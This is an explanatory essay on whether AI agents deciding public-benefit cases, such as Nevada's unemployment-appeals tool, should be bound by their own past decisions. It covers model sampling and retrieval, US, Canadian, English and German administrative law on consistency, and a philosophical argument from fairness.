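# Should AI agents in public administration be bound by their own past decisions?

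## What would it mean for an AI agent to be bound by its past decisions?

Public agencies repeatedly decide the same kinds of question, such as who qualifies for a benefit, which project gets a grant, or whether an appeal came in too late. Some now use AI agents for part of this work. An AI agent here means a system built on a language model that carries a case through several steps, such as reading the file, looking up the rules and proposing or issuing a decision. How far an agency must follow its past decisions is an old question for human officials. AI agents change it because their answers can vary for reasons unconnected with the case, and because one system may handle every case an agency has.

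### A late appeal

Suppose a claimant in Nevada, Ortiz, gets a letter refusing her unemployment benefits. She has 11 days to appeal, and the statute, as published on FindLaw, lets the agency extend that period "for good cause shown". Ortiz phones the agency to ask how to appeal, waits for someone to call back, and files eight days late. Last month another claimant, Webb, also filed eight days late after waiting for a call, and the agency's AI system accepted the appeal. Does the system now have to accept Ortiz's?

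Ortiz and Webb are invented, but real cases resemble theirs. In *Victor Robles v. State of Nevada Employment Security Division*, available on FindLaw, Robles had until 3 October 2022 to appeal and filed on 11 October, after asking the agency how to do it. The appeals referee (the official who hears such cases) found his testimony contradictory and saw no good cause for the delay. The Nevada Court of Appeals let that decision stand in March 2026, quoting an older US Supreme Court ruling that "the possibility of drawing two inconsistent conclusions from the evidence" is not by itself enough to overturn an agency's finding. Presumably a referee who believed Robles could have accepted the appeal and also been upheld. Most of the trouble with consistency comes from close calls like this one, which the written rule does not clearly settle.

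Cases are alike when they share every fact the applicable rule treats as relevant. Nevada's statute doesn't specify those facts, but Washington's rule for late appeals, published by the Washington State Legislature, lists them: the length of the delay, how excusable it was, and whether accepting the appeal would harm anyone else involved. Language difficulties and physical, mental or educational limitations bear on whether the delay was excusable. Ortiz and Webb are alike on these facts, regardless of their names or former employers. The claimant in FindLaw's *Julius Chick v. Employment Security Division, State of Nevada* differs from them because he appealed nearly 18 months late and said that he had either overlooked the notice or thought it did not matter. Robles is harder to classify. His delay matches theirs to the day, but the referee did not believe him, so cases with identical dates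 can still differ because of testimony at a hearing.

Being bound by past decisions is different from following a published policy. Massachusetts regulations give examples of good cause, and Mass Legal Services' *If Unemployment Benefits Are Denied, How Long Does a Claimant Have To* lists postal delay first. A Massachusetts claimant whose letter came late can cite the regulation and doesn't need anyone else's case. Nevada's wording is open enough that accepting Ortiz and refusing her may both fit the rule, and only a comparison with Webb reveals the inconsistency. A system can also be consistent and still break the law, as it would if it gave every claimant 14 days where the statute gives 11. A precedent, meaning an earlier decision that bears on how a later similar case is to be decided, matters most where the policy doesn't settle the case. An agency can reduce the number of such cases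 by writing more policy (it could announce that waiting for a promised call counts as good cause), but it would have to anticipate each situation.

### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model takes in text and produces text. For Ortiz, the input would contain the agency's standing instructions, the rule on late appeals, the hearing transcript and the documents in the file. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, a piece of text about four characters long. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. This loop produces both the decision and the reasons printed beside it.

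Suppose a model is about to write its decision on an appeal and gives "accept" a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45. If the software picks between them at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, it will refuse the appeal in about 45 of every 100 runs on the same file. A setting called temperature (T) makes the odds more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 0.60 to 0.40, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, part of the documentation for the platform behind Nevada's appeals tool, recommends starting at 1.0 and warns that a little variation can remain even at zero.

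Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund request from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that do not function and excluded minor inconveniences. The model approved the request in three of six runs. Airbnb refunds differ from public benefits, but the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation, as "good cause" does.

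The model retains nothing from Webb's case after the decision is issued. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the whole history with every request. A newer option keeps a conversation on the server, but only until five minutes after the last request. When Ortiz's file arrives a month later, the model therefore has no information about Webb's case unless someone has arranged to provide it.

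One arrangement is to store past cases, with their facts and outcomes, in a case base. When a new case comes in, software searches for the most similar past ones and places them in the model's input, a step called retrieval. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, each past case was a short fact sheet followed by its recorded decision. The file system in Anthropic's *Memory tool* works similarly, but the agent writes the notes itself and later reads them back, so only what it wrote down is kept.

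The other route is training, in which developers use past decisions to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a state technology award, says that referees' decisions and feedback are used to "refine the AI" but doesn't explain how. If that means training, Webb's case would slightly shift the odds for everyone who resembles Webb, but Ortiz could not cite it, and no official could look it up inside the model. So however an agency trains its models, it needs a searchable record of its decisions if claimants are to hold it to them.

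### Whose past decision?

It becomes unclear what counts as an agent's "own past decision" once the agency changes something about the agent. On the narrowest reading, the decision has to come from the same model version, meaning one fixed set of weights. Ortiz's claim would then not last long. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, the company released Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 on 24 September 2024 and retired it exactly a year later, after which no customer could use it. Robles filed his appeal in October 2022, had his hearing in June 2024 and received the Court of Appeals' decision in March 2026. A precedent tied to the model version could lapse before a late appeal reached a hearing. The agency may not notice the version change, since Google also offers model names that switch to the newest version automatically.

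A wider reading treats the agent as the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, search tools, settings and case base. Such a system can outlive several model versions, and it is closer to what people mean when they say "the system accepted Webb". But its boundaries are unclear. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the state's tool, in tests on old appeals, sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults were fixed. It is the same system by name before and after the repair, but it is hard to see why a decision based on the wrong law should carry the same weight as one made since.

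Or the past decision may be the agency's, whether the system or a human referee made it. Unlike the other readings, this one accounts for cases where the system and the agency disagree. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, quotes a description of the Nevada plan under which a referee who rejects the AI's recommendation revises the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Suppose the system had recommended refusing Webb's appeal, but the referee had accepted it. The system's own past decision would then count against Ortiz, while the agency's would count in her favor.

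For Ortiz, the agency reading is surely right. The agency sent both her letter and Webb's, and a recommendation that a referee rejected was only a draft. The model version still matters to anyone measuring the sources of inconsistency, but a claimant should not have to know which version processed her file.

### Four strengths of binding

Say the agency has kept Webb's case and the search finds it. How much should it count?

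An earlier decision might not count at all. The system would then decide Ortiz's case using only the rule and her own file. Older government software worked this way, without precedents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs hand-coded, because people write the decision rules directly in code. Its examples include the platforms that Texas and California use for benefit eligibility. Two claimants with the same entries get the same result, right or wrong, until somebody edits the code. A language model that samples its answers doesn't guarantee this, so leaving it unbound means accepting that some like cases will be decided differently.

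Under a duty to consider, the system has to take Webb into account but may then decide either way. Courts have sometimes interpreted "consider" strictly. Pasquale recounts an Australian case, Tickner v Chapman, in which a minister had relied on a summary of the representations he was required to consider. The judges held that a summary was not enough and that he had to apply his own mind to the representations. With an AI agent, an outsider could check only that the input included Webb's case in full and that the written reasons deal with it. Pasquale would not accept this as consideration, because he sees generative AI as "merely a next-token predictor" and holds that the referee has to do the thinking. Even if he is wrong about that, Rystrøm and colleagues raise a more practical concern about language models in general, which is that the explanation a model gives need not reflect what actually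 produced the decision. Written reasons that discuss Webb therefore don't prove that the model took Webb into account when deciding.

A presumption of consistency puts the burden on whoever wants to depart from a past decision, where departing means deciding a like case differently. The system must decide as before unless there is a sufficient, stated reason not to. Ortiz therefore wins by default, and to refuse her the agency would have to tell her, for instance, that the Webb decision misread the statute or that the rule has changed since. Distinguishing a precedent means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a relevant fact. If Ortiz had got her call back on day five and then let two weeks go by, the agency could refuse her without taking back anything it had decided about Webb. The strength of the presumption depends mostly on what counts as "sufficient", and if any plausible-sounding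 reason can defeat it, it is hardly stronger than a duty to consider.

Strict binding removes that option. If the cases are alike, Ortiz gets Webb's outcome, even if everyone now agrees that the Webb decision was a mistake. Software can enforce this from outside the model by comparing the new case with the stored ones and overriding any output that is inconsistent with them. This is easy for a delay counted in days but much harder for "excusability", which somebody has to judge before the program can compare it. A mistake also affects more people. If the agent wrongly decided in Webb's favour, everyone else who phones and waits is entitled to the same outcome. They would all have been refused if it had wrongly refused Webb.

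### What agencies do now

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals is the closest real counterpart to the system in the example, though it recommends decisions rather than making them. The state began working with Google in September 2023. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that hearings take place over Zoom, and that the AI compares the transcript with "relevant cases" and with state and federal law, then gives a referee a recommended decision to verify. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the $2.6 million tool was a few weeks from use, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, and the referee's review would take another 10 to 30 minutes. That spring, a column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, described the tool as already in service and complained that claimants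 could not opt out.

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation presents consistency as one of the tool's benefits. Its award entry lists "Case Consistency & Equity" as "Significantly Improved" but gives no figure to support this. The entry dates from 2025, when, according to later reporting, the tool had not yet handled live appeals. The department also describes recommendations "grounded in relevant statutes and precedents". It does not specify whether these precedents are court rulings or its own referees' decisions, and it gives no rule for a recommendation that departs from one. On that description, the tool has at most a duty to consider precedents.

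Nevada's contract does require the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. A tool can meet this target whether or not it treats like cases alike. Suppose that Ortiz and Webb both ought to win, and that the tool gets each case right with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The chance that it treats them differently is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. If its mistakes instead always fall on the same kind of case, the chance is zero, but claimants of that kind lose every time.

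AI's role elsewhere is sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than in Nevada's appeals. In late 2026 Blake reported, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, that Michigan, West Virginia and Nevada itself use AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. A flag doesn't decide a case, although it may determine whose case gets a second look. Kansas seems to let machines decide some cases. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work*, a trade-press summary from July 2026, reports that the state's labour department leaves "auto-adjudication" to machines while staff take the cases that need human judgement. The machines may well run hand-coded software, since PYMNTS does not mention a language model doing the adjudicating. Full AI agents remain rare in government. In June 2026 Rystrøm and colleagues considered them "still in their infancy" and gave the early example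 of an Estonian chatbot that fetches information from government databases to answer citizens' questions.

Recommendations can also become decisions in practice. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, told The Nevada Independent what he expected of the referees: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Pasquale likewise fears that busy referees will rubber-stamp plausible drafts to keep their output up. If they do, any inconsistency in the recommendations will carry over into the decisions.

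Some officials doubt that the human check will last. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI agents in general, not benefit decisions, and he attached conditions: minimal privileges for the agents, continuous monitoring and a sound framework for managing risk. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. An agency that applied Rojas's view to unemployment appeals would lose the referee, who is now the person most likely to remember Webb when Ortiz's file comes up.

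## When does the law hold officials to earlier decisions?

Courts developed rules for inconsistent officials long before agencies used AI, and a claimant like Ortiz could invoke them whether a referee or a machine had denied her claim. The United States, Canada, England and Germany all let an agency depart from its earlier decisions. They differ on how settled a practice must be before it has legal weight, and on what the agency then owes someone it treats differently.

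### United States: change openly and give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Nevada's unemployment appeals come under state law, but Nevada's courts apply a similar test. The test is lenient. The agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, and the court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's.

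The leading case on changes of position is the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2009), known as FCC v. Fox. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent language in broadcasts between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. For years its rulings had suggested that a single expletive, used only for emphasis, was not indecent. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC ruled otherwise. It then applied the new view to two older Fox broadcasts in which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn, though it imposed no penalty. A federal appeals court set the FCC's findings aside because it thought an agency that changes a policy must show why the old reasons no longer settle the matter and why the new rule serves the statute at least as well.

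The Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position, so it can't drop a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force. It also needs good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to persuade a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It is enough that the statute permits the new policy and the agency believes it is an improvement. The Court was willing to infer that belief from a "conscious change of course". The agency must give a fuller explanation if its new policy contradicts earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

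Under the Supreme Court's decision in FCC v. Fox, an American agency has to explain a change of policy, but almost any sensible reason will do. Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued for a stricter rule, under which an agency must give more justification for changing a policy than for making a new one. He relied on a 1973 opinion in which Justice Marshall wrote of a presumption that Congress's policies "will be carried out best if the settled rule is adhered to". The majority read that passage as requiring only enough explanation for a court to follow what the agency had done.

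Even this rule might not help Ortiz much. The FCC pointed out that its old leniency had rested on staff rulings and passing remarks, and that the full Commission had never ruled that a single expletive was acceptable. A decision to accept one late appeal looks more like a staff ruling than an agency policy. Ortiz would also struggle to show reliance. She had never heard of Webb when she was waiting for her call, so his case can't have led her to file late.

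In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled against the Department of Homeland Security over its decision to end DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the country as children. The department had ended the programme as unlawful. Even assuming the department was right about the law, the Court faulted it for not considering people's reliance on the programme or whether to phase it out. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recounts the case in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)*.

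But an agency can only change a position it has taken. This was the issue in FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025), which concerned applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) set out the history in *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their administrative law casebook. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assured manufacturers that it would not require any specific studies. Under an internal memo of July 2021, an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomised trial nor a study following users over time. A second memo in August relaxed this standard, but the agency withdrew that memo eight days later, just before refusing the applications.

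An appeals court called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling because, according to the National Law Review, the appeals court had read vague and heavily qualified guidance as a definite position. The Court also rejected the argument that manufacturers had counted on lenient enforcement, because a company's guess about how strictly an agency will enforce the law does not count as serious reliance (reported in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). Hickman and her co-authors think the decision makes the doctrine more formal. A court first asks whether the agency changed its position, and only then whether it did so knowingly and for good reasons.

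The duty to explain a change is also limited where the statute itself settles the matter. In early 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered an agreement that let the tax authority share people's addresses with immigration enforcement. The judges found that the statute clearly allowed this, and agreed that sending the case back for an explanation of the change would be "a useless formality". Shaw reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that the duty to explain remains where Congress has left the choice to the agency, as it does with words like "reasonably necessary or appropriate". "Good cause" also seems to leave the choice to the agency.

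### Precedent inside American agencies

FCC v. Fox is about policies, and an agency can decide thousands of cases without announcing one. Some agencies therefore make individual decisions binding in later cases. Christopher Walker, Melissa Wasserman and Matthew Wiener studied this practice for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They reviewed nearly twenty agency appeal systems, including every high-volume one, and interviewed the top officials at most of them.

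*Precedent in Agency Adjudication*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that a decision is precedential when it announces a rule that binds the agency's adjudicators until the agency overrules it. An official who hears cases at the first level must always follow the precedent, and one who refuses faces certain reversal and perhaps discipline. The head of the agency must follow it too, but may overrule or modify it after explaining why.

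The study found that agencies vary enormously in how they use precedent. Some treat all their appeal decisions as precedents, and others select a few. The Social Security Administration and the Board of Veterans' Appeals deliberately treat none of their decisions as precedents and rely instead on detailed regulations and guidance. Both handle huge numbers of individual benefit claims and are among the agencies that most resemble Nevada's. The veterans' board issued nearly 100,000 decisions in 2022, about twice as many as all the federal courts of appeals together. Many other agencies had given the question little thought, and their procedural rules didn't mention precedent.

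The study led to ACUS's Recommendation 2022-4, *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022), which leaves each agency to decide whether to use precedent. An agency might decide against it, for example, because its decisions mostly depend on the facts of the individual case, or because there are so many that adjudicators "cannot reasonably be expected to identify those which should control future decisions". Under the recommendation, an agency that selects its precedents should look for decisions that answer a new question, clear up confusion or resolve a conflict between earlier decisions. When an agency rejects a precedent, it should overrule it expressly and explain why.

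Under this scheme, Webb's success would probably not bind anyone. ACUS notes that first-level adjudicators rarely issue precedents, so an appeal body would usually have to rule on promised phone calls and designate its ruling as precedential. The Freedom of Information Act also generally forbids a federal agency to use a decision as precedent against a private party unless the agency has indexed the decision and posted it online. A federal AI agent that searched an unpublished case base and refused a claimant because of old refusals could violate that prohibition.

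### Canada: the burden of justifying a departure

When a Canadian court decides whether an official decision is reasonable, it considers the law and facts that bear on the decision, including the body's own past decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada described this approach in the leading case, its 2019 judgment on Alexander Vavilov. The Registrar of Canadian Citizenship had cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate in 2014 because his parents had worked for the Russian government as spies. According to *The spies who saved judicial review*, a summary by the law firm Stewart McKelvey, the Court found that the registrar had interpreted the Citizenship Act unreasonably, and it confirmed that Vavilov was a citizen.

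The legal scholar Paul Daly quotes the relevant passages in *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, on Administrative Law Matters. People "are entitled to expect that like cases will generally be treated alike", and the outcome should not depend merely on who decides. A decision maker who departs from "longstanding practices or established internal authority" must justify doing so in the reasons for the decision. This presumption of consistency applies to individual decisions as well as to announced changes of policy.

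But a single decision about Webb is not a longstanding practice. If the agency had accepted twenty late appeals from people waiting for a promised call, Ortiz would have a much stronger case under Canadian law. The official refusing her would have to show that those cases were different or explain why the agency was no longer following them.

Daly advises tribunals to keep a database of past decisions and a regularly updated manual on recurring issues, and their members to stay in contact with one another. Each decision should identify the relevant earlier ones and either distinguish them or justify not following them. If the parties haven't supplied any, the member should record that. Daly expects lawyers to use past decisions "as weapons" in areas with many cases. A claimant without a lawyer would have to depend on the tribunal's own search.

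In Pepa (2025), Canada's Immigration Appeal Division mistakenly followed precedents that did not apply. Dorinela Pepa entered Canada with a permanent resident visa, but it expired before the hearing that led to her removal order. The statute gives a right of appeal to a foreign national who "holds" such a visa. The Division relied on the precedents to decide that her visa had to be valid when she appealed, and it refused to hear the case.

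Those cases were weaker than they looked, as Daly explains in Administrative Law Matters' *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies*. One, Hundal, had interpreted an older version of the provision, and several of the Division's later decisions had relied on it without analysing the new wording. Another concerned a visa that the authorities had revoked, whereas Pepa's had expired. The Division brushed aside a case that favoured her, also on the old provision. A majority of the Supreme Court held that a decision maker acts unreasonably by relying on clearly distinguishable cases without explaining why they still matter. The two dissenting judges thought that neither the change in wording nor the difference between revocation and expiry affected the result.

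AI agents that use retrieval can make the same error. A search for similar cases can easily return a decision made under repealed wording, along with ten later decisions that copied it. The ten copies look like settled practice, but they add no reasoning to the original.

The majority in Pepa also told reviewing courts to check whether a tribunal has justified its use of old precedents, not whether those precedents were correct. The majority went on to hold that only one reading of the statute was reasonable. Justice Rowe, concurring, thought that holding unnecessary and risky. Daly agrees with Rowe. He also thinks "it is often better to be consistently wrong than consistently inconsistent", and warns tribunals not to take the case as permission to be inconsistent.

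### England: promises, open minds and mistakes

English law can protect a person's "legitimate expectation" when an authority has made a clear promise, or has followed a practice so regularly that people can reasonably expect it to continue. Often this only entitles the person to a fair procedure, such as a chance to comment before the authority changes course. Sometimes a court enforces the promise itself. In Coughlan (1999), a health authority had promised severely disabled patients that they could live at a particular home for as long as they chose, and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power.

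Nobody promised Ortiz anything about late appeals. If the person who answered her first call had told her that the deadline would be extended until someone called back, she would have some basis for a claim. Webb's success alone does not amount to a promise or a regular practice.

Under the rule against fettering, however, officials who have discretion from Parliament may adopt a policy for using it, but must not apply the policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In British Oxygen (1970), the government had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25 each. A company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, got no grant for them. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials were still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Following a precedent automatically would cause the same problem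 as following a policy automatically, so strictly binding decision makers to their past decisions is probably unlawful in England wherever a statute gives them discretion.

The UK Supreme Court held in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) that someone who has received no promise cannot demand equal treatment for its own sake. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the competition regulator, had investigated price-fixing in the tobacco market. Six companies admitted infringements in return for reduced penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies appealed, and the OFT assured it that it would share the benefit of any successful appeal. Six others appealed and won, and the OFT repaid TM Retail's penalty with a contribution towards interest. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had also settled but had received no such assurance, asked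 for the same and were unsuccessful.

The Court of Appeal thought that the OFT had breached a duty of equal treatment, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision. Lord Carnwath held that English administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment and that consistency is "a generally desirable objective, but not an absolute rule". He accepted that the companies had a legitimate expectation because the OFT had told them it would follow equal treatment principles, but this did not settle what they could claim if the OFT failed to do so. If a department advertises the consistency of its AI system, as Nevada's does, that would not give every claimant a right to the same outcome.

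Irrational inconsistency can still make a decision unlawful. Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, says the judgment requires uniform treatment unless there is a valid reason for a difference. The authority decides whether a reason is valid, and a court intervenes only if that decision is irrational. The OFT had a good reason to treat TM Retail differently, because the company had relied on the OFT's assurance and could probably have appealed late and won if the OFT had broken it. The other two companies had knowingly taken the risk that someone else's appeal would succeed.

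Lord Sumption added that the OFT had made a mistake in giving TM Retail the assurance, and that the others had no right to have it repeated. *Two wrongs don't make a right* (2018), from Monckton Chambers, a set of barristers' chambers involved in the case, draws the general lesson that an authority need not repeat a mistake that benefited one party. The House of Lords had taken a similar view in *O'Brien* (2007), on compensation for miscarriages of justice. Lord Briggs said that if an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating people unequally, it may decide whether avoiding the mistake or treating them equally matters more, as long as it acts lawfully and rationally.

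An English authority that thought it had been wrong to accept Webb's appeal could therefore refuse Ortiz and tell her why. If it still thought the Webb decision was right, it would need another reason to refuse her, and it is hard to think of one on the facts of the two cases.

### Germany: a settled practice becomes binding

German law comes closest to binding an authority to its own practice. Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, provides that all people are equal before the law. Where a statute gives an authority discretion, the authority usually comes to use it in a regular way, often by following internal guidelines. The guidelines are not law and don't directly give anyone rights. But once the authority has regularly decided one way, refusing the next applicant in the same position without an objective reason violates Article 3. Lawyers call this the self-binding of the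 administration.

Suppose an office's guidelines offer grants for heat pumps in houses built before 1990, but the office has been paying them for newer houses all year. The owner of a house built in 1995 can claim a grant, because German courts look at the office's actual practice. They still cite a 1979 subsidy judgment of the Federal Administrative Court for this approach, and have applied the approach in many disputes over coronavirus aid to businesses. The office can end the practice if, say, money is running short, but it must then apply the new practice to everyone in the same position and can't single out one applicant for refusal.

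Self-binding applies only to lawful decisions. If the age limit for houses were in the statute instead of the guidelines, paying for a newer house would be illegal, and an applicant who pointed to an earlier payment would be asking the office to break the law again. German lawyers call this principle "no equality in injustice". Article 20 of the Basic Law binds the executive to the law, and if unlawful decisions were binding, officials could change a statute by ignoring it often enough. The person who received the unlawful grant may be allowed to keep it, since German law protects some people who relied in good faith on money awarded to them, but that protection doesn't extend to the next applicant. Lord Briggs would let an English authority choose whether to repeat a mistake, but a German authority may not repeat one that breaks the law.

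Ortiz would gain little from self-binding, because German law generally treats relief from a missed deadline as a right. If she missed the deadline through no fault of her own, the authority must let her appeal proceed, and a court can decide for itself whether she was at fault. Webb's case might help her argue that she wasn't, but it wouldn't bind the authority or the court.

### Where the rules assume a human decider

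All four systems expect an authority to have a reason for departing from a settled position, and all allow it to correct mistakes. But an authority can give its reason only if somebody has noticed the departure. When human officials change a policy, it is usually safe to assume that somebody has noticed. The majority in FCC v. Fox relied on this assumption when it inferred from a conscious change of course that the agency believed in its new policy.

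Suppose instead that Webb and Ortiz got different answers only because the software samples the model's output. Nobody has changed a policy, and there is no new belief to infer. The refusal resembles the silent departure that the US Supreme Court prohibited, unless an official or a program compares the files before the letter goes out. It is also unclear whether reasons written by a model would count as an explanation. After the e-cigarette case, an agency might argue that it never had a position on promised phone calls, only a series of outputs. I would not expect a court to like that argument, but the doctrine does not rule it out.

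The Canadian concern that outcomes might depend on who decides also has to be adapted to AI agents. One agent may handle every appeal, so the decision maker is nominally always the same, but the outcome can still depend on the run or the model version. That is no fairer to Ortiz than an outcome that depends on which referee was on duty.

The English rule against fettering discretion requires a decision-maker who is willing to listen. If software overrides a model whenever the model's output conflicts with a stored case, a claimant's new argument cannot succeed, however good it is. A system under a presumption of consistency fits the rule better, provided a new argument can actually change the result.

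Some American agencies' reasons for avoiding precedent also depend on human limits. ACUS worries that adjudicators can't find the controlling decision among tens of thousands. Retrieval software can search that many in seconds, so volume alone is now a weaker objection. Choosing which result should control is still difficult, and the tribunal in Pepa chose wrongly among only a handful of cases.

*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) explains that section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of appreciation. Past practice counts most where an authority has discretion, so the general rule keeps machines from deciding alone in those cases. Cases where an authority's internal rules limit its own discretion are borderline, and automation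 may be lawful if only one option remains in practice. The separate code for social benefits is looser and permits full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official.

German scholars have also debated whether a fully automated decision is an administrative act. Such an act traditionally expresses an authority's intention, and here no official has formed one. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, others reply that the law already recognises permits that take effect when an authority fails to answer in time, even though nobody intended to grant them.

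A tool that only recommends decisions, like Nevada's, faces few barriers in German law. But in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, the European Court of Justice held that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a bank refuses credit, even though the bank formally decides. EU data protection law prohibits such automated decisions in principle. The case was not about an administrative decision, but by the same reasoning, a recommendation that referees almost always sign could count as the decision itself.

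## Why follow an earlier decision that may be wrong?

English law allows an authority to depart from an earlier decision that it believes was a mistake. But the earlier decision may have been right. In *O'Brien*, two officials assessed very similar facts and reached different conclusions, and nobody could show which of them had made the mistake.

Thirteen-year-old Carl Bridgewater was killed during a burglary at a farm in the English West Midlands in 1978. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey received life sentences for his murder and were still in prison eighteen years later, when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. The state owed both men compensation. An independent assessor sets the amount and must take any other convictions into account when valuing losses such as damage to reputation. Sir David Calcutt, who assessed Robinson's case, deducted 10 per cent because of his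 long criminal record. Lord Brennan, who assessed Hickey's case later, deducted 25 per cent, although Hickey's record was no worse than Robinson's.

Hickey argued that he should have had the same deduction as Robinson. The first judge accepted that a single assessor would not have treated the two men so differently. But he thought each deduction reasonable by itself, and Lord Brennan had simply disagreed with the lower figure. Hickey also lost in the highest court, the House of Lords, in *Regina (O'Brien and others) v Independent Assessor* (2007). Lord Bingham went further than the first judge. In his view, an assessor who thinks an earlier award was too generous is not entitled to follow it.

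Perry (2023), a legal scholar, argues in *Consistency in Administrative Law* that Hickey should probably have won. Perry defends the rule that an official should decide a case as an earlier official decided a similar one, unless the later official is more likely than the earlier one to be correct. An official who merely believes the earlier decision was wrong should still follow it.

It isn't obvious what is wrong with deciding like cases differently at different times. An official who breaks a promise or ignores an announced policy goes back on a commitment, but nobody had promised Hickey anything. An official who thinks at the same time that the same facts deserve both 10 and 25 per cent holds contradictory beliefs, but people can change their minds without being irrational. Perry gives the example of someone who believed yesterday that Johannesburg was the capital of South Africa and today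 believes that it is not. He therefore looks for the fault in how the decisions treat the people concerned.

### What fairness requires

Perry considers three versions of the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Under the strong version, an earlier decision is a conclusive reason to decide a later like case the same way. That version can't be right, because it would force officials to repeat earlier mistakes. If 10 per cent was too small a deduction for Robinson, Lord Brennan should not have had to repeat the error.

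The moderate version gives officials a reason to decide similar cases alike, but other reasons can outweigh it. An official would then have some reason to repeat a mistake, but usually a stronger reason not to. Perry thinks even this claim is too strong. Imprisoning Robinson for a murder he did not commit gave the state no reason at all to imprison Hickey too.

Under Perry's weak principle, fairness gives an official a reason to decide like cases the same way, but only if the earlier decision was correct. Suppose an immigration officer ought to refuse two identical visa applications, but refuses one and grants the other. The principle explains why the person refused can complain that someone no different got better treatment, even though the refusal was correct.

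In *Precedent and Fairness*, a companion article about courts, Perry also considers a strong principle limited to generous mistakes. Under this principle, if the agency was too kind to Webb, it would have to be equally kind to Ortiz. Perry concedes that the principle may be sound but argues that it can't support precedent in ordinary lawsuits, where being kind to one side means being unkind to the other. This objection is less convincing for public benefits, where the agency is often the only other party. It is more convincing when the budget is fixed, because a grant awarded by mistake takes money from another applicant.

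The weak principle has a gap because it depends on the order of the decisions. In the visa example, that order should hardly matter to the person refused. Yet if the mistaken grant came first, the principle gives the officer no reason to repeat it, and Perry holds that refusing the second applicant is then not unfair. If the agency had been wrong to accept Webb's late appeal, Ortiz would be in the second applicant's position, and she might reasonably feel that Perry has explained away her complaint.

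### The fairness bonus

The weak principle only tells officials to repeat correct decisions, which they should do anyway. It still matters because officials don't know for certain which decisions were correct. Lord Brennan, for example, believed that 10 per cent was too low, but he could have been wrong.

Perry compares the choice to one between two pinball machines. The odds of winning are the same on both, but a win earns two free turns on the left-hand machine and only one on the right, so anyone would play the left. Likewise, suppose that two officials disagree and are equally likely to be right. The later official is as likely to be correct by following the earlier decision as by departing from it. But if the earlier decision was correct, following it is also fair, and departing never has that added benefit, so the later official should follow the earlier decision.

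*Precedent and Fairness* puts this as an inequality. Let E be the probability that the earlier decision-maker was right, and L the probability that the later one is. Let C be the value of a correct decision and F the additional value of a fair one. Departing from the earlier decision is then worth L × C, and following it is worth E × (C + F). The later decision-maker should follow if

E × (C + F) > L × C.

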